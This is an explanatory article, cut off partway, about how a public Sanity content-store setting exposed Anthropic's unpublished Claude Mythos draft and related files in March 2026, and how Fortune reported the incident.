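# How Anthropic's content-management misconfiguration exposed the Claude Mythos drafts in March 2026

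## What happened in March 2026, and how a website's content store works

In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website to anyone who knew how to request them. Fortune magazine broke the story on 26 March. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Fortune technology reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) attributed the figure to Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge cybersecurity researcher whom the magazine had asked to examine the material. Many of the files were leftovers such as unused banners and logos, but they also included a draft blog post announcing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies. Anthropic cut off access after Fortune told it about the problem. The company acknowledged that draft content had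 become accessible through one of its "external CMS tools", blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", and said that the files did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its core infrastructure.

At that time Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes: Haiku, the smallest, cheapest and fastest; Sonnet, in the middle; and Opus, the largest and most capable. The strongest model on sale was Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, presented it as an upgrade to "our smartest model". The draft announced a model above all three sizes. A second article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), came out two minutes after the first and reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was already testing the new model with a small group of customers.

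Anyone could read the files without a password. According to Nolan, Anthropic kept all the content for its website in one central system, which returned its contents to anyone who sent a suitable request, including material that had never appeared on the site.

### Content management systems, with and without a head

A content management system, or CMS, is software that staff use to write, store and publish a website's material. Without one, changing a sentence on a site usually means asking a programmer to edit a file. *Content management system (CMS)* (2026) describes how the team behind Simpler Grants, a US government website project, looked for an alternative. The project's developers kept the site's text in data files, and the team wanted staff with no technical training to be able to make changes themselves.

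One of the team's requirements was a configurable sequence of previewing, approving and publishing. Most organisations want something similar, so a CMS routinely holds text that the public is not supposed to see yet. An announcement may wait there for weeks while colleagues check it, alongside pictures for posts that nobody finished.

In an older, "monolithic" CMS such as WordPress, the same program stores a post and builds the web page, and readers normally see the text only as a finished page. Melvær's *Headless CMS Explained* describes this design as a database, an editing interface and a single display layer, all tightly coupled.

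A headless CMS has a database and an editing interface but no display layer. Melvær calls the stored content the "body" and the place where people see it the "head". The CMS delivers content through an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses from which programs can request data. The customer writes separate software to turn that data into web pages. This takes extra work, but it lets the same text feed a website, a phone app and the screens in a shop. The parent company of Burger King, for example, manages content for more than 29,000 restaurants this way. The Simpler Grants team also chose a headless set-up, in which the open-source CMS Drupal passes content to a website that the team builds separately.

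Melvær works in marketing at Sanity, which sells a headless CMS, and lists security among the advantages of such systems, arguing that keeping content separate from its presentation gives attackers less to target. That is reasonable when the danger is a break-in through the software that displays the pages. But the separation also gives the database its own internet address, so someone has to decide who may send requests to it.

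That central database is the content store. Fortune calls Anthropic's a "data store", a "data cache" and a "data lake"; Sanity calls its own Content Lake. Anthropic's statement to Fortune did not name the product it used. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a post by an independent developer on iter.ca, identifies it as Sanity. The developer noticed that image addresses on Anthropic's site contained a Sanity project identifier, and that an archived copy of the leaked post included a query in GROQ, Sanity's query language. Requests to Sanity's servers under that identifier then returned the text of Anthropic's live website. This is about as firm as an outside identification can be, so Sanity's documentation is a fair guide to how the store worked, though it covers the product in general and not the settings Anthropic had chosen.

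### From the writer's screen to the reader's browser

Suppose someone at a company with this kind of set-up writes a blog post. She types a headline and some paragraphs into the editing interface and picks a date. The CMS saves her work in the content store as a document, which is a structured text record. In Sanity, the record is in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values, with separate labels for the headline, body and date. According to Sanity's *Documents*, the record also has a unique identifier and a type, and the sample in the documentation includes when it was created and last updated. The archived copy of the Mythos draft contained the same kind of creation timestamp.

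Her post needs a picture, and perhaps a PDF for readers to download. These are assets: uploaded files such as images, PDFs and audio recordings. The text record does not contain the file itself. The store keeps the file separately, gives it its own web address and holds a small document describing it, to which the blog post can refer. (Fortune sometimes uses "assets" for everything in Anthropic's store, text included.)

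While she is still working, the post is a draft. Sanity marks drafts by putting `drafts.` in front of the identifier, and only logged-in users can read them. When she clicks Publish, the software copies the contents into a document without that prefix and deletes the draft. The finished text is now in the content store, but she has not yet made a web page.

When a reader follows a link, the browser sends a request to the company's web server, which then builds the page. According to MDN's *Introduction to the server side*, part of a beginners' course for web developers, the server usually interprets the request, reads the information it needs from a database, combines it with an HTML template and sends back the result. A template is a page layout with gaps, here for a headline, a text and a picture. With a headless CMS, the database is the content store, which is often on another company's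 computers, and the web server reads it through the API.

Anthropic's site seems to have worked this way. The developer at iter.ca found that a reader's browser never contacted the CMS for text, and presumed that a server fetched the content from Sanity and inserted it into templates. Images also came through an Anthropic address, which relayed them from Sanity's, so an ordinary visitor would have had little reason to suspect that a separate store existed.

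### A post with no page

The web server requests only what its programmers have written it to request. If they have made templates for news items and research papers, and a colleague stores the text of a product launch that needs its own layout, that text won't appear on the website until a programmer writes the code for its page. Publishing a document in the store doesn't require such a page to exist. Sanity's documentation uses "published" for any document that is not a draft or a "version", which is a copy that staff prepare for a planned release. A post can therefore be published in the store while readers of the website have no way to come across it.

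The developer at iter.ca thinks this happened to the Mythos draft, and that Anthropic had published the post in the CMS but had not added the code to generate a page from it. This is an inference from outside Anthropic, but two things support it. Nolan describes the leaked item as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date, which is what a document looks like before a template turns it into a page. And if Sanity hides true drafts from everyone without a login, a record that strangers could read without one cannot have been a draft in Sanity's sense.

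Anthropic described the exposed files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". The two accounts are compatible. To an editor, a draft is a text that nobody has approved for release, while in Sanity it is a record whose identifier begins with a particular word. The Mythos post could easily have been a draft in the editor's sense but not in Sanity's.

### No link to it, but still open

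The content store has its own address, so anyone can send it a request without going through the website. A request sent without a login or an access token (a kind of password for programs) is called unauthenticated, and a setting determines whether it succeeds. Sanity groups documents into datasets, and Sanity's *Datasets* compares each one to a database. Anyone can query a public dataset, but querying a private one requires a valid token.

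Sanity's *Keeping your data safe* recommends public datasets for websites whose pages are assembled in the reader's browser, because the browser has to fetch the text straight from the store. Anthropic's server fetched the text for the reader, and a server can hold a token without showing it to anyone. The developer at iter.ca found that the store still answered unauthenticated requests.

In Sanity's documentation, such a request is a short web address with three variable parts: the project's identifier, the dataset's name and a query. The sample query is a single asterisk, which matches every document. Anthropic's project identifier and dataset name both appear in the image address that the developer copied from the company's public website. An outsider had to know the pattern for the request or get it from an AI model, as this developer did with Claude.

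Sanity's *Assets* explains that the address of each asset file contains a hash, a string of characters that the software computes from the file's contents. The hash in the Anthropic image address on iter.ca has 40 characters, each a digit or one of six letters, which allows more than 10 to the power of 47 combinations, too many for anyone to find a file by guessing. But the store also holds a document about every asset, and if the dataset is public, an unauthenticated request can retrieve these documents, which include the files' addresses. Anyone who has an address can open the file, even if the owner later makes the dataset private, because that setting hides the list of addresses but doesn't restrict access to the files.

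Security specialists have long had a name for the general mistake, "direct request". MITRE's *CWE-425*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces it to the "false assumption" that people can reach a resource only by a given navigation path. MITRE's example is an administrator's page that opens for anyone who types in its address. Anthropic's case does not fit perfectly, because the entry describes software that fails to enforce a restriction. A public dataset has no restriction to enforce, so Anthropic's content store was working as its settings required. Anthropic's phrase "human error" does not specify whether someone assumed that a post without a page was out of reach or nobody thought about the setting at all.

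### Timeline

Fortune's publication times are in US Eastern time.

- 13 March 2026: creation and last edit of the Mythos draft in the content store, by iter.ca's reconstruction.
- 26 March: Fortune alerts Anthropic, which stops the public from searching the store and retrieving documents (the first fix).
- 26 March, 10:25 pm and 10:27 pm: Fortune publishes its two articles.
- 27 March: by morning Anthropic has switched off all unauthenticated access (the second fix), after an email from the developer at iter.ca the night before.
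- 7 April: official announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initiative with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and others to secure critical software.

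## How the content store came to answer requests from anyone

Fortune traced the exposure to an unchanged default setting that made anything Anthropic staff uploaded to the central store public unless someone explicitly made it private. Cybersecurity professionals who had analysed the material told the magazine that the company seemed to have forgotten to restrict some documents it did not want the public to see.

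In the second article, Nolan writes that a CMS of this kind typically gives each uploaded file a public web address and leaves the file open to anyone until a user changes the setting. The professionals therefore blamed user error. Nolan inferred that many images, PDFs and audio files had become public this way.

This explains the pictures and PDFs well enough, but it is a poorer fit for the Mythos draft, which was a text document and not an uploaded file. Sanity, the product Anthropic seems to have used, has different rules for text documents and uploaded files.

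### The reconstruction on iter.ca

According to the independent developer at iter.ca, who investigated the leak, the store answered unauthenticated requests because Sanity by default lets anyone read a project's published content. The default exists so that a web page can fetch its text while it loads. Anthropic's site fetched its text through a server instead, so the company could have turned off unauthenticated reading without affecting visitors, but it had left it on.

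However, an outsider cannot see how that server sends its requests, and it may have been sending them without a token. Programmers sometimes choose this deliberately, and Ash (2021) describes the reason in *Missing Sanity documents in unauthenticated query results*. Ash had built a website that read from Sanity with a token, and noticed that it was showing visitors unfinished drafts. A request with a token can return drafts along with published documents, and Ash had not filtered them out. The simplest fix was to remove the token, because Sanity never returns drafts to an unauthenticated request. Sanity's security guide now recommends omitting the token from any request that must return only published documents.

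This method requires a public dataset. It stops a company from showing a draft on its own site by mistake, but it also lets anyone read whatever the company has published in the store. If Anthropic's server worked this way, the site depended on the open setting, and Anthropic had to give the server a token before closing the store to the public. It could have done this quickly, and it did switch off unauthenticated access overnight.

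The developer advises other Sanity customers either to avoid publishing anything confidential in the store or to turn off unauthenticated access.

### Public and private datasets

Sanity's main control is the visibility setting, which makes an entire dataset public or private. An administrator can change it in the web console or with a one-line command from Sanity's *Datasets CLI command reference*.

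According to Sanity's *Access Control*, a person who sends an unauthenticated request has the identity "everyone", which automatically belongs to a group with permission to read. The same page includes the warning "All documents published in the Studio in a public dataset are publicly available". (The Studio is Sanity's editing interface.) Strangers can't upload anything, though, because uploads require a login or token and permission to create documents, according to Sanity's *Assets API reference*.

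Customers do not always expect this. In an exchange on the help pages of Sanity (2023), a new customer had swapped one project identifier for another in a web address and seen the second project's data. The customer asked how to stop other people from doing the same, and was told that anyone can query a public dataset and that hiding all its documents would require making it private.

Datasets are also public by default. A customer who creates a project from the command line is asked to choose between public and private, but Sanity's *Projects CLI command reference* includes an option to skip the questions. Anyone who uses it gets a public dataset called "production". Sanity's instructions from April 2024 already included a standard set-up with a public dataset of that name, so the default is older than the leak. Anthropic's dataset has a different name, so somebody chose at least the name,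 but they may not have considered visibility, since a user can supply a name and still skip that question.

When Sanity introduced private datasets, it told customers in the release note that they "may now choose" between public and private ones, which implies that they previously had no choice. Sanity's free plan still includes only public datasets. The paid Growth plan allows private ones, and the Enterprise plan adds custom roles, which give different users access to different documents. In a public dataset, anyone can read every published document, whatever roles the customer has set up.

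### How a dot in the identifier hides a draft

A public dataset can still contain documents that strangers cannot read. Sanity decides which ones by checking whether the document's identifier contains a dot.

Sanity's *IDs and Paths* explains that dots in a document's identifier act as separators, like the slashes in a file path. A document called `post-123` is at the top level, or root path, while `drafts.post-123` is one level down, in a group named "drafts". Unauthenticated requests can read only the top level, so any document with a dot in its identifier is private.

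This is why the `drafts.` prefix protects unfinished work, and why publishing a post in a public dataset, which moves the text to the top level, opens it to everyone. Text for a planned release is also protected, because its longer identifier, such as `versions.r1234.post-123`, contains dots too. If someone requests a private document by its exact identifier, the response leaves out the contents and, according to Sanity's *Doc API reference*, lists the identifier as omitted with the reason "permission".

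The rule can surprise experienced programmers too. After Ash removed the token, all documents of one type disappeared from the results, although they were published. Ash had created them with a script and given them identifiers such as `album.1253203484` to avoid clashes with other documents. The dot had accidentally made them private. Ash called this "a pretty big gotcha" and planned to use a hyphen or an underscore instead.

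A customer can also use the dot on purpose to keep a record private. Sanity suggests identifiers like `contacts.abc123`, which work even on the free plan. But staff can't set them in the editing interface, which generates a random identifier for each new document, so a programmer has to create the records in code. A customer could instead keep confidential material in a second, private dataset and copy each document to the public one when it is ready. A company on the Enterprise plan can also make its only dataset private and give its website a token that can read only certain documents.

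### Images, PDFs and other uploaded files

The rule about dots also applies to the records that describe uploaded files. In Sanity's example, the record for a picture called `bicycle.jpg` has an identifier made up of the word "image", a string of characters, the picture's dimensions and the file type, joined by hyphens and an underscore. Because the identifier contains no dot, the record is at the top level, and in a public dataset anyone can read it as soon as the picture is uploaded.

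As a result, when an editor adds a picture to an unpublished post, Sanity hides the text but not the picture's record. It also doesn't hide the record of an unused banner, or of a PDF that a colleague uploaded to email the link to a few guests. A stranger can find any of these files even if no published post includes them.

The record contains the file's address, size and original filename. If a photograph has location data, the record also includes the latitude and longitude. Nolan reported that one exposed image had a title describing an employee's "parental leave". She does not say where the title came from, but it may have been the filename, in which case a stranger could have learned about the leave without opening the picture.

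Making the dataset private hides these records but does not restrict access to the files, which has been a problem for customers with confidential material. One customer building apps that would contain confidential PDFs asked whether Sanity could secure the files. The automatically generated answer in Sanity's *Does anyone know if its possible to have PDFs within an app* quotes the documentation's claim that the address usually "provides enough security through obscurity", although the file itself is public. For highly sensitive files, the answer suggests a separate storage service.

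Sanity lets customers restrict individual files, but only in its Media Library, a separate tool for managing them. According to Sanity's *Asset visibility*, files there are public unless the uploader chooses otherwise, and users can make them private later. Only logged-in users and people with a "signed" link can open a private file. However, Sanity delivers files through servers that keep copies, which can keep delivering a file for up to 30 days after someone makes it private. Sanity therefore advises customers to make sensitive files private before uploading them.

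### The rules in March 2026

The current text of Sanity's security guide dates from October 2026, seven months after Fortune's articles on the leak, but older copies of the documentation indicate that the rules it describes probably already existed in March.

The best-documented rule is that documents with a dot in the identifier cannot be made public. Ash quoted a sentence stating this from Sanity's documentation in September 2021, and the April 2026 copy of Sanity's page on identifiers has it word for word. In April 2025, Sanity's access guide included the warning that everything published in a public dataset is publicly available. A copy of the security guide dated 19 March 2026, a week before the exposure became public, already described files as open to anyone with the address, even in a private dataset.

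Private files in the Media Library are a newer feature, but they also predate the leak. A Sanity release note from September 2025 mentions a filter for public and private files. On 7 January 2026, Sanity's *Improved responsive panel behaviour, sidebar popovers, and support for private assets* (2026) announced that editors could select private files from within the Studio, although customers with an older version of the Studio could still use only public ones. A week later, Sanity's *PDF previews, signed URLs, static video renditions, and draft indicators* (2026) announced links that expire after a set time. Anthropic could have used these features by March only if it had the Media Library and a recent enough version of the Studio, and nobody outside the company has established whether it did.

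### The identifier of the Mythos draft

The archived copy of the leaked post contains a request for a document with the identifier `featureMythos`, which has no dot. A saved draft would have had the identifier `drafts.featureMythos`, and Sanity would not have returned it to anyone without a login. The identifier is therefore strong evidence for the developer's view that the Mythos draft was published in the store.

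After Anthropic had removed the current revision of the post, the developer at iter.ca used the same identifier to retrieve an earlier one from Sanity's servers without logging in. The conclusion therefore does not depend only on the archived copy, which someone could have altered.

The identifier, `featureMythos`, is also unusual because it is a readable name, whereas the Studio generates random ones. Somebody probably set it in code. That would make sense for a launch page with its own design, and it fits the developer's guess that the text was in the store before the page's code was ready.

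It is also possible that nobody clicked Publish. Sanity counts every document as published unless it is a draft or a version, so a document that a program creates under a plain name is published from the start. A programmer at Anthropic might have loaded the text into the store to test a page and accidentally made it readable by anyone on the internet. This would be the reverse of what happened to Ash, whose script made finished documents private. But an editor could equally well have published the post by hand, and the identifier does not show which happened.

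The developer says the document was created and last edited on 13 March. If the dataset was already public then, anyone could have read the post for almost two weeks before Fortune contacted Anthropic.

### An invented example

Suppose a company that makes garden tools keeps its website's content in Sanity. The store contains a post about pruning roses, which is live on the site, and a saved draft about next year's prices. It also contains an announcement of a new lawnmower, which a programmer has published in the store but which has no page yet. The other two items are an unused banner image and a PDF of the programme for a private dealers' weekend.

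The table shows what someone without a login can do with each item. In the last column, the dataset is still public, but the company keeps its files in the Media Library and sets them to private before uploading them.

| Item | Public dataset | Private dataset | Public dataset, files set to private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live post, `post-101` | Can list it and read it | Can read it on the website, but not in the store | Can list it and read it |
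| Saved draft, `drafts.post-102` | Can neither list it nor read it | Can neither list it nor read it | Can neither list it nor read it |
| Post published in the store without a page, `mowerLaunch` | Can list it and read it | Can neither list it nor read it | Can list it and read it |
| Unused banner image | Can list its address and open it | Cannot list its address, but can open it if they already have the address | Cannot open it, though they can list any record of it in the dataset |
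| PDF about the dealers' weekend | Can list its address and open it | Cannot list its address, but can open it if they already have the address | Cannot open it, though they can list any record of it in the dataset |

The lawnmower announcement corresponds to the Mythos draft. To hide it, the company would have to make the dataset private or turn the announcement back into a saved draft. The option to set files to private would not help, because it does not apply to text.

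The PDF corresponds to Anthropic's document about the retreat for European chief executives. A private dataset would stop strangers from finding it, which would be enough for most purposes. The PDF would still open for anyone who had its address, whether a dealer had forwarded it to them or they had copied it while the dataset was public. To protect both the announcement and the PDF completely, a company would need both a private dataset and private files.

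### Where Fortune's account and the documentation differ

In Fortune's account, files were public by default and staff could make each one private. That fits Sanity's Media Library but not an ordinary dataset, where files have no private setting. Sanity's sample record for a file in the library has an access policy field with the value "public". If Anthropic had uploaded its images and PDFs straight to the dataset, staff would have had no way to make them private.

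The limited evidence suggests that Anthropic's files were stored in the dataset. The image address that the developer found on Anthropic's website has the same structure as the addresses Sanity's documentation gives for files in a dataset, with the project's identifier followed by the dataset's name. This is only one image out of thousands, and other files may have been in the library. But many of the exposed files were left over from past blog posts, and some of those may well be older than the option to make files private.

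The professionals who spoke to Fortune may have been thinking of the dataset's own setting, which is also public by default. If so, they agree with the developer at iter.ca about the cause. But Nolan's wording, that the company had forgotten to restrict "some documents", suggests that staff made a choice about each item and sometimes got it wrong. With a public dataset, a single setting would have exposed every file and every published document. This more simply explains the total of close to 3,000, although staff might not have bothered to restrict thousands of old logos and banners even if they could.

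Who made the mistake depends on which setting exposed the files. If it was a setting for each file, the people who uploaded the files were responsible. If it was the dataset's visibility, whoever set up the website probably made the decision, perhaps long before anyone wrote about Mythos. An editor who later uploaded a PDF might never have seen the setting.

Neither version of Fortune's explanation fully accounts for the exposure of the Mythos draft. Sanity hides text by default until someone publishes it or a program stores it under a plain name. Somebody had therefore taken a step that made the draft public in Sanity's terms, knowingly or not, rather than merely neglecting to restrict it.

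### The possible human errors

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and has not said what the error was. A dataset left public best fits that description, because visibility is a configuration setting, public is the default, and this one setting would explain the exposure of both the text and the files. It may not have looked like an error at the time. If the store at first held only material that was already on the website, there was little reason to make it private, and the setting became dangerous once staff began storing details of unannounced products and private events there.

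Publishing the Mythos draft in the store may have been the error that Anthropic meant. An editor or programmer who believed that nobody could see a post without a page would have thought this was harmless. It is a mistake in using a CMS, not in configuring it, but a spokesperson replying to a journalist might not have made that distinction. The draft could leak only if the dataset was public and the post was published in it, while the unused images could leak if the dataset was merely public.

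Leaving files public in the Media Library would match Fortune's description most closely. Staff could have corrected that mistake one file at a time, but it cannot explain how strangers read a text document, so Anthropic would have had to make a second error.

The dataset may also have been private at first and become public later. Sanity warns free-trial customers that their private datasets revert to public if they do not upgrade by the end of the trial. There is no sign that Anthropic was on a trial, and how quickly it shut off unauthenticated access suggests that it was already paying for a plan with private datasets. Switching a dataset between private and public takes one command, so an employee could also have made it public for a test and forgotten to change it back. The developer at iter.ca tested the store only after the leak, so the reconstruction cannot show how long the dataset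 had been public.

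## Who found the files, and what "close to 3,000" counts

At least three people had examined the exposed files by the time Fortune published its articles: the reporter, Beatrice Nolan, and two security researchers, Alexandre Pauwels and Roy Paz. Paz is a senior AI security researcher at LayerX Security. Published accounts disagree about which of them found the files.

In her article about the new model, Nolan cites documents "separately located and reviewed" by Paz and Pauwels, and says Fortune asked Pauwels to assess the material. In her article about the security lapse, she names only Pauwels, again as a researcher Fortune had approached. She does not say that Fortune approached Paz or explain how the magazine learned of the files.

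Other publications give conflicting accounts of who found the files. According to Quartz, Nolan "identified the exposed data", and Paz and Pauwels then assessed it at Fortune's request. Techzine credits Paz and Pauwels with the discovery and says Fortune then reviewed the documents and informed Anthropic. The developer at iter.ca also understood that Fortune had got the post from the two researchers.

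Nolan's text is closer to Techzine's version, since "located" suggests that the researchers did more than read copies a journalist had sent them. But Techzine leaves out Fortune's request to Pauwels. Quartz writes that Fortune asked Paz as well, which neither of Nolan's articles says.

However, Quartz's account of Nolan's role has a basis in Fortune's own coverage. In a newsletter on 27 March, Fortune (2026) called the incident a breach "discovered by Fortune's Bea Nolan". Four days later, its newsletter *Eye on AI* (Fortune, 2026) called the story her "scoop", which only means that she reported it first.

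These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Nolan may have learned of the store, either from Paz or on her own, and asked Pauwels to check it. A careful checker would send requests to the store directly rather than rely on someone else's copies, so Pauwels could have located the documents without having discovered the leak. Paz could also have been checking someone else's find, although nothing in Nolan's articles indicates this.

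Pauwels's own description fits this reading. Pauwels is a PhD student working on ways to hide who is messaging whom in apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. A University of Cambridge profile page lists both Fortune articles under news stories that journalists had asked Pauwels to comment on. The list also includes a November 2025 Fortune article about an AI shopping agent that collected a worrying amount of data on its users, so Fortune had consulted Pauwels before. A researcher who had discovered the Anthropic files might have described their role differently, but this is only a heading over a short list, not an account of what happened.

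Paz's quoted remarks from the following weeks are about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than the March discovery. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026), Paz comments on the tool's leaked code. In *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks* (Konrad, 2026), Paz discusses a LayerX report on how attackers could misuse the tool. Nolan's phrase "separately located" therefore remains the best evidence of Paz's part in the March discovery.

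Who found the store affects how likely it is that other people had found it too. If Paz and Nolan each found it independently, others probably had as well. If one of them showed the other where to look, there may have been only one discovery. Pauwels probably didn't find it independently, given Fortune's request.

### From a picture to the content store

Nolan does not describe how anyone found the store. The developer at iter.ca thinks the image addresses on Anthropic's website are the easiest way to tell that the site uses Sanity, and anyone else could have started from them too. Anyone who knows the supplier can request a single record or every publicly readable record from the store, and compare the results with the website. Nolan twice calls the store "publicly searchable", which suggests that the people who examined it worked in roughly this way.

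Sanity also lets outsiders watch a public store as it changes. An ordinary request returns the store's contents at that moment and then ends, while a WebSocket connection stays open so that the server can keep sending updates. The developer found that Sanity has an address for WebSocket connections, through which a program can follow all the changes in a CMS. Someone running such a program could learn of a new post as soon as an employee published it in the store, without checking the website.

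The developer guesses, with a question mark, that someone was monitoring Anthropic's store, possibly in this way, and saw the Mythos draft appear. The dates do not fit this very well. The document dates from 13 March, but Fortune did not contact Anthropic until 26 March. Someone who was watching would have had to keep the news to themselves for almost two weeks, or spend that time persuading a journalist and waiting while she checked it. That is possible, but the developer also found the gap "interesting".

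Watching for changes would also have missed the leftovers from old posts, because nobody was changing them. To find those, somebody had to request a list from the store. Anyone who did so after 13 March, while the dataset was public, could have found the Mythos draft in the same search. A single search in late March would therefore explain everything Fortune reported, even if nobody had been watching for changes.

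Nolan points out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, make such searches easier. These tools can collect publicly accessible files, identify how they relate, write queries that scan a whole dataset, and detect patterns in file names that a person might miss. The developer at iter.ca made limited use of Claude, for the requests to Sanity's servers.

Nolan does not report that Paz, Pauwels or anyone at Fortune used an AI tool. An experienced programmer would not have needed one, because Sanity's documentation explains the requests. AI makes more difference to people without that experience and to anyone who wants to check hundreds of companies' websites, so a store is less safe than it was when few people would have bothered to look for it.

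### Whether the draft was genuine

Fortune had two reasons to think the draft announcing Anthropic's most powerful model was real rather than a hoax. Both researchers had found documents in the store themselves, and the draft had the structure of a web page. The structure alone is weak evidence, since anyone who knows how a CMS stores posts could fake it. It is stronger evidence here because the draft was in a store that also held Anthropic's published articles, and strangers could read that store but not write to it.

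Anthropic's reply removed most of the remaining doubt. The company acknowledged that the draft blog post came from its CMS and told Nolan that it was developing a general-purpose model, which it considered the most capable it had built. None of the statements she quoted included the name Mythos or Capybara. Anthropic first used the name Mythos publicly in its official announcement in April.

This confirmed the document that Fortune had read, but not the copies that soon appeared online. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) was updated on 27 March to discuss the "allegedly" leaked posts. These were two versions of the same text, with the model named Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. In the Capybara version, someone had replaced the name in the title and body but missed the subtitle, which still stated that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos.

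That slip matches an oddity in Fortune's report. Nolan quoted a passage about preparing to release "Claude Capybara" but also reported that the document described the training of Claude Mythos as complete. She concluded that the two names appeared to refer to the same model. A text in which the name had been only partly changed would contain both names. But the copies became public after Fortune's articles, so a skilled forger could have written them to fit her quotations.

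The developer at iter.ca began investigating mainly to find out whether the leak was real, starting from a copy archived by someone using the name M1Astra. The text is labeled "V1" in the page's source code. The Decoder also calls the Mythos version "v1", so it was probably describing the same copy.

The developer's retrieval of the article from the revision history is the strongest evidence that the text circulating online came from Anthropic's store. However, the developer did not publish the retrieved text or mention the Capybara version, and nobody can repeat the check because Anthropic has since closed the store to outsiders. Still, Anthropic's confirmation, the quotations in Fortune and the developer's retrieval are consistent with one another, so a forgery is unlikely.

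M1Astra's copy also contains a clue about how someone obtained the text. The query in its source code requests one document by its exact identifier, `featureMythos`, rather than searching for posts about new models, so whoever wrote it already knew the identifier. That person may have seen it in an earlier list of the store's contents or got it from someone else. The developer does not say who M1Astra is or how M1Astra got the text, which could have come directly from the store or from someone who had already accessed it.

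### What Pauwels counted

The figure of close to 3,000 comes from Pauwels alone, and Nolan words it cautiously, writing that there "appeared to be" that many publicly accessible assets in the store that were linked to Anthropic's blog but had never been published on the company's news or research sites. The store also held everything Anthropic had published, so the figure does not give its total size.

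Neither of Nolan's articles explains how Pauwels made the count, but the wording implies taking everything the store will show to a stranger and subtracting whatever already appears on the relevant pages of the website. Suppose the garden-tool company from the earlier example has grown a little, and a researcher obtains a list of 70 items from its store. The researcher then goes through the news and gardening-advice pages of the company's website and ticks off every item that appears there. All the numbers are invented.

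| Type of item | In the store | On the news and advice pages | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Banners and logos | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| PDFs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Text documents | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 52 | 18 |

The researcher could correctly report that 18 unpublished items were open to the public. Ten were banners and logos. A designer may have uploaded four banners for a spring sale, and the company used one and left the other three in the store because nobody had a reason to delete them. Five items were spare photographs of roses and hedges, and one was a PDF of an old warranty leaflet. Only the other two were sensitive: the programme for the dealers' weekend and the announcement of the new lawnmower.

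Anthropic's exposed files seem to have been a similar mixture. Nolan mentions many unused images, banners and logos, along with "several" files that appeared to be private or internal. She gives no breakdown, so the exact proportion of sensitive files is unknown, but "several" out of almost 3,000 is a very small share.

The result of such a subtraction depends on which pages the researcher checks. If three of the five spare photographs are on the garden company's jobs page, a researcher who checks only the news and advice pages will count them as unpublished even though they are public. Anthropic kept the content for its whole website in the store, but Nolan mentions a comparison with only the news and research sites. Pauwels may have allowed for this by counting only files linked to the blog. If not, some of the 3,000 may already have been public elsewhere on the site.

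The total can also include several versions of the same picture, because Sanity stores even a one-letter correction to a banner as a new file. But the count would have missed any saved drafts, which Sanity hides from the public, so Anthropic may have had more unpublished material than Pauwels could see.

It is also unclear whether the figure includes text, because Fortune uses the word "assets" loosely. For the garden company, leaving out text would lower the total from 18 to 17. The difference could be larger for Anthropic, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many unpublished posts the store contained.

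Other publications dropped some of these qualifications when they repeated the number. Quartz wrote that the files had not appeared on "any" of Anthropic's public-facing pages, which is a broader claim than Nolan's. In its first short report, The Decoder described the material as nearly 3,000 "internal documents", although most of it may have been pictures that Anthropic had once intended for the public. Five days after her first articles, Nolan shortened the description to "close to 3,000 files". This is accurate as a rough total, but a reader who saw only the later article could easily think it meant thousands of secrets. The figure also includes files that were not about Mythos. The Decoder describes only two versions of one post about the model.

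### Other possible readers

Besides Nolan, Paz and Pauwels, the developer at iter.ca certainly got into the store, and M1Astra may have. There could have been many more. Someone who wanted to use the files quietly, such as a competitor or an investor, would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

It is also unknown when outsiders first had access. The Mythos draft was in the store for less than two weeks before Fortune contacted Anthropic, but the banners and logos could have been publicly accessible for much longer.

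Web services commonly log the requests they receive, so Anthropic or its supplier may be able to tell how often outsiders queried the store and when they started. The statements Fortune quoted in March do not mention such logs.

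## How Fortune reported the exposure and what Anthropic said

Fortune told Anthropic about the open store on Thursday 26 March, after the magazine had reviewed the material and Pauwels had assessed it. Fortune published its two articles that night, when readers could no longer look up the files.

### Two articles, two minutes apart

Nolan's article stamped 10:25 pm Eastern time is about the security lapse. She explains how outsiders could request unpublished files, gives Pauwels's count and reports what Anthropic said about the cause. She mentions an unreleased model but does not name it.

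The name Mythos appears in the 10:27 pm article, which covers the model and the retreat for chief executives. Nolan quotes seven passages from the draft about the new tier above Opus, the model's higher test scores, its power, the risk of hackers misusing such models, and the plan to give early access to organisations that can use it to strengthen their own software. She paraphrases other parts, including the admission that the model was expensive to run.

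She also relates the draft's warnings to recent events. In February, OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity. Anthropic had earlier caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations. The draft's claims, though dramatic, therefore continued a trend that both companies had already described in public.

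Fortune left out several details. Neither article gives the store's web address or names the company that supplied the CMS, and Nolan describes the requests only in general terms. She does not name the retreat venue, which she describes as an 18th-century manor turned hotel and spa in the English countryside, or identify the employee whose parental leave appeared in the title of an image. Fortune printed only extracts from the Mythos draft.

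Nolan does not explain these omissions. Leaving out the address was sensible, because Anthropic's first fix was incomplete and outsiders could still retrieve earlier versions of documents until the next morning. But this was only a small obstacle, since the developer at iter.ca worked out the address.

### Anthropic's statements, one at a time

An Anthropic spokesperson, whom Nolan does not name, replied to Fortune with five claims about the exposure. Outsiders could check some of them much better than others.

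Anthropic's first claim was that "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" had made draft content accessible. The developer identified the CMS as Sanity, which supports the claim that the tool was external. Nobody has reported that the software malfunctioned, though the word "issue" could suggest it did.

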